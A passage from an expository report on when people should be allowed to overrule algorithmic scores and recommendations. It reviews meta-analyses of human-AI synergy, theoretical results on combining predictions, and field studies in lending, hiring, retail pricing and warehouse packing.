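Neither average shows directly whether a loan officer or judge should be able to overrule a score. The update excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it doesn't cover typical credit and bail scores. The 2024 analysis includes simple models, but its results come mostly from short tasks in artificial settings, and 44% come from crowdworkers paid to do small jobs online. Participants in such tasks usually have little private information, which can make overrides look less useful than they are at work. But they also have no sales target to meet or election to win, which can make overrides look less harmful.

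The results also varied widely. In the 2024 data, about 98% of the variation in g against the better performer came from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss. If they are normally distributed around −0.23, the combination would beat both performers in about 42% of settings. The raw counts are similar, with 140 of 315 results on accuracy in decision tasks (44%) favouring the combination. Because the effects vary this much, a bank can't learn from the average whether its own loan officers help.

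An average can also hide rare but serious errors. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, which reproduces the reviews of the 2024 paper, one reviewer argued that such errors are why organisations insist on human involvement in high-stakes decisions. The reviewer expected combinations to beat AI on average less often as AI improved, but didn't think this would end collaboration. Vaccaro and colleagues responded by recommending measures that weight errors by how serious they are. The pooled results still use each experiment's own measure, so they can't show whether people protect against serious errors as screeners in Allegheny County did when the risk tool displayed wrong scores.

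### Choosing the benchmark after the fact

Researchers use the same data to decide whether people or the AI performed better and to set the benchmark, which can make combinations look worse than they are. Suppose people and an AI are equally good and combining them changes nothing. One of the two averages will still be slightly better by chance, and the combination will seem to fall short of it. With 30 participants per average, the expected bias is about −0.10, nearly half the average loss in the 2024 data. With 100 participants, it is about −0.06.

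The bias almost disappears when one performer is clearly better, because luck then seldom changes which one comes out ahead. If the true gap is half a standard deviation, the bias is below 0.01 with 30 participants. The gaps in the 2024 data were usually much larger. Where the AI was better, for example, the combination was 0.74 above people and 0.54 below the AI, which implies a gap of about 1.3. The choice of benchmark may therefore exaggerate the average loss a little, but it can't explain the 0.54 loss where the AI was better.

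*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) distinguishes the best single performer from a stricter benchmark, the best available answer in each case. In the earlier example with 300 disagreements, someone who always knew whom to believe would get 900 cases right. The pair that scored 810 beat the better performer by 10, but got 90 cases wrong that one of them had answered correctly. When researchers score numerical predictions by squared error, switching to the stricter benchmark lowers every design's result by the same amount, so it can change whether a design counts as achieving synergy, but not which design is best.

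### Evidence that people can do better

Some of the losses may come from experiments that gave people no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the papers included feedback on which answers were right.

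Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, human-AI combinations had an average g of 0.12 when people received feedback and −0.17 when they didn't, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when people also saw explanations of the AI's answers, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. This could be why explanations made no difference overall in the original analysis, since people may need to see the right answers to learn which explanations to believe.

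The evidence is tentative because only 24 results combined explanations with feedback and no experiment assigned feedback at random. Berger and colleagues also note that feedback helps less when it is late or noisy. A loan officer may wait a year to see a default, and the hiring managers who overruled job tests generally didn't supervise the people they hired.

People may also do better if the AI's confidence is a good guide to when it is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this with several AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how likely they were to be more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. Raising that likelihood by 20 percentage points increased the combination's accuracy, relative to the better performer, by about 4 points.

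*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found clear synergy in a stock-ordering experiment. People working with a language model scored 0.534 on average, 10% above the 0.484 scored by the better of the two without the other. But both received recommendations from a conventional ordering formula even when they worked separately, so the experiment shows that people, the model and the formula together did better than the formula with either people or the model.

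Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone and others while chatting with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, two language models from 2024. Working alone, people got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, they estimate that people gained 24 percentage points from working with GPT-4o and 16 from working with Llama.

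They call these gains synergy, but the figures compare the pair with the person alone, and a gain over the person alone is usually called augmentation. The pairs also passed the stricter test for synergy, which is to beat whichever of the person or the model does better alone. Pairs with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone, and pairs with Llama beat people alone, who did better than Llama. However, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* used the same two models and found that GPT-4o did better alone than with a person, so the finding for GPT-4o is uncertain.

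Part of the gain seems to come from conversation. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, which they couldn't have done by copying its answers. On questions both the person and the AI would probably have got wrong, pairs did 4.6 points better than if they had always deferred to whichever was more likely to be right.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's answer and an explanation but could not ask it anything. On average, people with this advice did better than both people alone and the AI alone. But they gained only on questions the AI got right, and on every question it got wrong they did worse than people without advice. They achieved 21% to 38% of the gain possible if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. In one of the three tasks, logical reasoning, the evidence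 of synergy no longer held once Riedl and Weidmann accounted for which questions were chosen. Credit and bail scores are also one-way advice, so this older experiment is probably the better guide to how people use them.

Skill at working alone correlated only moderately (0.34) with skill at working with the AI. People whose messages took account of what the AI knew or needed to know tended to do better with it, but not when working alone. This comparison was not randomised, and clear messages may get better answers whether or not the person was considering what the AI knew. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an organisation that gives discretion only to its best unaided decision-makers may not be choosing the people who would use that discretion best.

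### When synergy is possible

When the AI performs better than the people, Campagner and colleagues' test for synergy requires the AI to be wrong in more than half of the overrides. The test assumes that people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it. But in one of the seven clinical datasets, orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures in X-rays sometimes changed their answer after the AI had agreed with it. These changes turned 16 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, a net loss of 6 correct answers.

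Campagner and colleagues prove that synergy is still possible if the gains from disagreements are larger than this loss. When the orthopaedists overrode the AI, they corrected 45 of its errors and rejected 9 of its right answers, a net gain of 36. When they deferred to it, they corrected 38 of their own errors and gave up 5 of their own right answers, a net gain of 33. Both gains are well above the loss of 6. Together, the orthopaedists and the AI were 88% accurate, compared with 79% for the orthopaedists alone and 78% for the AI alone.

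The AI outperformed the clinicians in all four datasets without synergy. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts fit algorithm aversion better. When clinicians in these datasets were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer about 85% to 91% of the time, so they were still usually willing to overrule it. But they also kept their own answer 59% to 84% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right.

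*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining a person's and an AI's probability estimates into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless the rule essentially always follows the same one. This holds even when both are calibrated, meaning that when either gives an event an 80% chance, it happens 80% of the time.

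For example, suppose a loan officer and a model each estimate the chance of default on 200 loans.

| Loans | Officer's estimate | Model's estimate | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| **120** | 80% | 80% | 120 |
| **30** | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| **30** | 40% | 80% | 0 |
| **20** | 40% | 40% | 20 |

The officer gives an 80% chance of default to 150 loans, of which 120 default, and a 40% chance to 50 loans, of which 20 default. The officer is therefore calibrated, and so is the model. If each predicts a default whenever the estimated chance is above 50%, each is right about 150 loans. Following whichever is more confident, meaning further from 50%, does worse. That rule predicts a default for all 60 loans on which they disagree, none of which default, so it is right about only 120 loans. Averaging the two estimates gives the same result.

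The theorem has one exception, which resembles Meehl's broken-leg case. Following one party by default is safe if the other overrules it only when completely certain. Being 95% sure is not enough, because the two may disagree in exactly the cases where the confident one tends to be wrong.

The theorem also doesn't rule out synergy when more information is available. Peng and colleagues point out that combinations can work reliably if the two parties' errors are independent, or if someone has learned from past cases how their predictions relate to each other and to the outcome. In the example, a lender that knew that loans never defaulted when the officer and the model disagreed could predict default only when both estimates were 80%, and would classify 180 of the 200 loans correctly. But because of the selective labels problem, it could discover this pattern only by making loans on which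 the two disagreed.

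## Rules and prompts that change how people use their discretion

An organisation that lets people override an algorithm can still limit the number of overrides, change what people see before they decide, or change the recommendations themselves. Many of these measures are meant to make people follow the algorithm more often, but doing so doesn't always improve results.

In the earlier example, a person who overrides an algorithm in 200 of 1,000 cases corrects 60 errors and creates 140, which lowers the number of right decisions from 800 to 720. Suppose a new rule halves the number of overrides, raising adherence from 80% to 90%. Its effect on decisions depends on which overrides it stops. If it stops a random half, 760 decisions are right. If it stops only harmful overrides, 820 are right, which is better than the algorithm alone. If the person gives up all 60 good overrides and still makes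 100 harmful ones, only 700 are right.

### Limiting the number of exceptions

In *Selecting Applicants*, Frankel (2019) works out how many exceptions to a test a firm should let a hiring manager make. As in the model by Hoffman and colleagues, the manager has private information about applicants' quality but may also be biased towards some of them. The firm can't tell whether a choice is due to information or bias, and it can't pay the manager for good hires, but it can decide how many people the manager may hire at each test score.

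The best limit on a manager's discretion makes the last person hired at each score equally good. Suppose a firm must hire six of twelve applicants, and a test rates six of the applicants green and the other six yellow. The manager ranks the applicants within each colour, and the firm knows from past records how long people at each rank usually stay.

| Manager's ranking within the colour | Green | Yellow |
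|---|---|---|
| **1st** | 130 | 120 |
| **2nd** | 126 | 116 |
| **3rd** | 122 | 112 |
| **4th** | 118 | 108 |
| **5th** | 114 | 104 |
| **6th** | 110 | 100 |

If the firm follows the test alone, it hires the six greens, who stay 120 days on average. A manager with full discretion might hire the top three of each colour, who average 121. The best choice is four greens and two yellows, who average 122, so the firm should allow two exceptions. A third exception would replace a green who stays 118 days with a yellow who stays 112.

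If the manager's ranking had no relation to quality, greens would average 120 days and yellows 110 at every rank, and the firm should allow no exceptions. Frankel proves more generally that, when quality, signals and bias are normally distributed, hiring should follow the test more closely if the manager is less informed or more biased.

Frankel also simulated a firm that fills 32 jobs from 96 applicants. The firm divides the applicants into four equal groups by test score, and the manager must hire 20 from the top group, 9 from the second, 3 from the third and none from the bottom. Under this rule, the average hire was about 0.57 standard deviations better than the average applicant, compared with 0.48 under both full discretion and the test alone. A firm that finds no difference between full discretion and no discretion could therefore still gain from a rule in between. Frankel chose the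 numbers partly to make the gain large, so the simulation isn't an estimate of how much a real firm would benefit.

A more flexible rule lets the manager hire anyone as long as the average test score of the hires is high enough. A manager who finds several excellent candidates with low scores can hire them all by filling the other places with more high scorers to keep the average up. In the simulation, this rule achieved 96% of the largest possible gain over hiring by the test alone, compared with 85% for a rule that fixed the number of hires from each group.

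Setting either limit is harder when the firm doesn't know its managers well, because a manager who wants many exceptions may be unusually well informed or unusually biased. Frankel shows that a firm unsure only about bias should hold every manager to the same average score. If the firm is also unsure how much managers know, it may do better to set a minimum average score and let managers with little information to add choose a higher one.

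The firm could estimate a manager's knowledge and bias from the test scores and later performance of people the manager hired with full discretion. But a manager who expected this might hire differently at first to get a looser limit later.

In theory, the firm could do better still by hiding the test results and asking the manager to rate every applicant. Honest ratings should agree with the test to a predictable extent because both reflect the applicants' quality, and favouritism would weaken that agreement. If the firm threatens to hire at random whenever the agreement is too weak, the manager's best choice is to be honest. The firm could use this rule only if it knew exactly how accurate an honest manager is.

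Frankel uses theory and simulation, and assumes that managers learn about applicants without effort. A real manager who can make only two exceptions may put less effort into interviewing applicants with low scores. A firm can also limit overrides by their predicted quality instead of their number, as Huelden and colleagues suggest for price changes at Zalando.

### Showing the algorithm's reasons

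Under a cap on overrides, people must still decide which ones to make. *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment in lending, tested whether seeing the algorithm's reasons helps them decide. Some loan evaluators saw the main factors behind each recommendation, and others did not. Lu, one of the researchers, described the results to ASU News.

Evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons disagreed with it about as often as those who didn't, but their overrides were more selective and more likely to improve the decision. The useful overrides came mainly when those reasons seemed to contradict each other. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusing a borrower while highlighting a steady income and a clean repayment record. An evaluator who notices this has a specific reason to recheck the case.

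The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases. Evaluators rejected fewer borrowers who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who would default. The evaluators and the algorithm together performed better than either did alone. Lu described the direction of these effects but not their size.

Lu considers the decisions fairer because wrongful rejections harm qualified applicants. This sense of fairness doesn't cover whether the lender treated different groups of borrowers more equally.

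ASU News presents the experiment as encouraging loan officers to question the AI, but a general instruction to be sceptical might not have the same effect. Lu found that evaluators who disagreed too often made worse decisions.

Explanations made no clear difference on average in the laboratory experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. They may have helped in the loan study because evaluators could compare the explanations with one another and with the loan file. An explanation that only makes a recommendation more persuasive could lead people to follow it more often without helping them spot errors.

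Decisions can improve even as people follow recommendations less closely. When Credit2B gave suppliers a slider for adjusting credit lines, the suppliers set lines further from its recommendations, and their customers paid more promptly.

### Feedback on results

The fashion retailer Zara tried to get its managers to follow a pricing tool's recommendations more often by changing what they saw on screen. The tool, which Zara had built to recommend prices for its end-of-season sales, raised sale revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot in two countries. Zara then introduced it elsewhere but let managers in each country override it, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied their decisions. In the winter 2010 sale, managers followed 61% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46% in countries where franchises ran them.

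Before they had the tool, managers usually cut a price if stock would otherwise be left over at the end of the sale. This can reduce revenue. A shop that sells 70 of its 100 coats at €50 earns €3,500, while one that sells all 100 at €30 earns €3,000. Managers seem to have kept following the old rule, since they were more likely to override the tool when stock was selling slowly. In the typical case, the tool recommended no further cut that week, while managers cut prices by about 20%. Their pay already depended on revenue, so misaligned incentives are an unlikely explanation.

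In summer 2011, Zara began showing managers their revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. This had no clear effect on adherence. A year later, Zara added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, which made the current figure easier to interpret. For example, a manager at 45 percent could see that the sale was going better than the previous year's, which had been at 40 percent. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own shops.

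Zara changed the display for everyone at once, so the comparison isn't a randomised experiment. Managers of Zara's own shops had helped to improve the tool, and if the new display also raised their adherence, the estimate for franchises is too low. Adherence rose most, by 15 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the tool least, and fell by 5 points among those who had followed it most. Some of this pattern could be chance, because unusually high and low figures tend to move back towards the average.

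Revenue relative to the value of the initial stock was also higher in the winter 2013 sale than in winter 2010, but changes in fashion or the economy over those three years could explain the difference. The pilot is better evidence that the tool can raise revenue, but it did not test the new displays. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe their results on the displays as preliminary.

Feedback is also less likely to help if people have a reason to pursue a different goal. The Chinese lender that brought back loan officers addressed this by counting defaults in the officers' evaluations.

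### Allowing for predictable overrides

An organisation can also adapt the algorithm to the people who use it. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this at the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm tells workers which box to use for an order and how to pack the items. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed them down.

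Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why workers departed from the algorithm's instructions. Sometimes workers had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times they couldn't follow the instructions exactly or didn't want to, perhaps because the items would fit only in one awkward arrangement.

The researchers built a new algorithm that predicts when a worker is likely to switch to a larger box and changes the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

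Adherence and speed therefore both improved. But larger boxes cost more to buy and ship, so if the new instructions call for them more often, the company has to weigh that cost against the time saved.

Adjusting an algorithm's recommendations to fit the overrides people are expected to make works best when those overrides do little harm or are hard to prevent. Suppose the company behind the hiring test gave a green rating to any applicant a manager was likely to prefer. Managers would make fewer exceptions, but they would hire the same people, who would leave the job just as soon.

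People may also respond to the adjustment. Hotel managers in a study by Garcia and colleagues seem to have done this when they gave less weight to exaggerated price recommendations.

### Fitting advice to what the person knows

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) starts from the fact that a recommendation matters only if it changes a decision. If a person will make the right choice in some cases whatever the algorithm recommends, the algorithm can focus on the cases where the person is unsure.

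Suppose ten applicants are identical in the data an algorithm uses, which don't include the job each person wants. Six are engineers, all of them good, and four are salespeople, only one of whom is good. Since seven of the ten are good, the algorithm's most accurate recommendation is to hire them all. A recruiter who follows it makes the right decision on seven of the ten.

Suppose the algorithm recommends hiring none of the ten candidates. A recruiter who knows that the engineers are good hires all six of them and follows the algorithm's advice to reject the four salespeople. Nine of the ten decisions are then right, even though the recruiter overrode the algorithm six times.

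McLaughlin and Spiess tested this idea in an online experiment with 1,083 people, who each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, and the algorithm had data on the applicant's personality type. All of the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of those in sales and 40% of those in communications. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four algorithms or no advice.

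| Advice | Correct decisions | Decisions that departed from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 69.5% | – |
| **Most accurate prediction** | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| **Prediction, but silent for some personality types** | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| **Tailored to non-engineers** | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| **Tailored to non-engineers and silent for some types** | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The best possible algorithm would have been right 76% of the time by itself. Participants who received the most accurate predictions only matched it, while those who received the other three kinds of advice did better. An organisation that chose the kind of advice that people followed most often would have picked the most accurate predictions, which led to the fewest correct decisions.

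A perfectly rational person would have made one mistake in 25 decisions with advice that was tailored and sometimes withheld. Actual participants who got this advice made about five, and did no better than those whose advice was tailored but never withheld. McLaughlin and Spiess think the more complicated rule may have been harder to use.

Withholding advice can still be useful. Noti and Chen (2023) found that withholding it in some cases made people rely on it more when they did receive it. Sending some X-rays to a radiologist who can't see the AI's prediction follows similar reasoning.

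Tailored advice is risky because some of it is wrong if people follow it without thinking. In the example with ten applicants, a recruiter who wrongly rejected more than two of the six engineers would do worse than with the ordinary prediction. Participants in the experiment were well protected against this mistake because they could see exactly how the algorithm worked and how many applicants of each kind were good, and they had to pass a short test before they began. But a busy recruiter prone to automation bias might reject good engineers.

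The researchers also knew exactly what private information participants had, which an employer seldom does. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest training the algorithm on the mistakes people made without advice, so that it recommends a different choice where they tend to go wrong. But the selective labels problem would hide some of those mistakes, such as when a lender turned away good borrowers. Another option is to randomise recommendations for similar cases and compare the outcomes.
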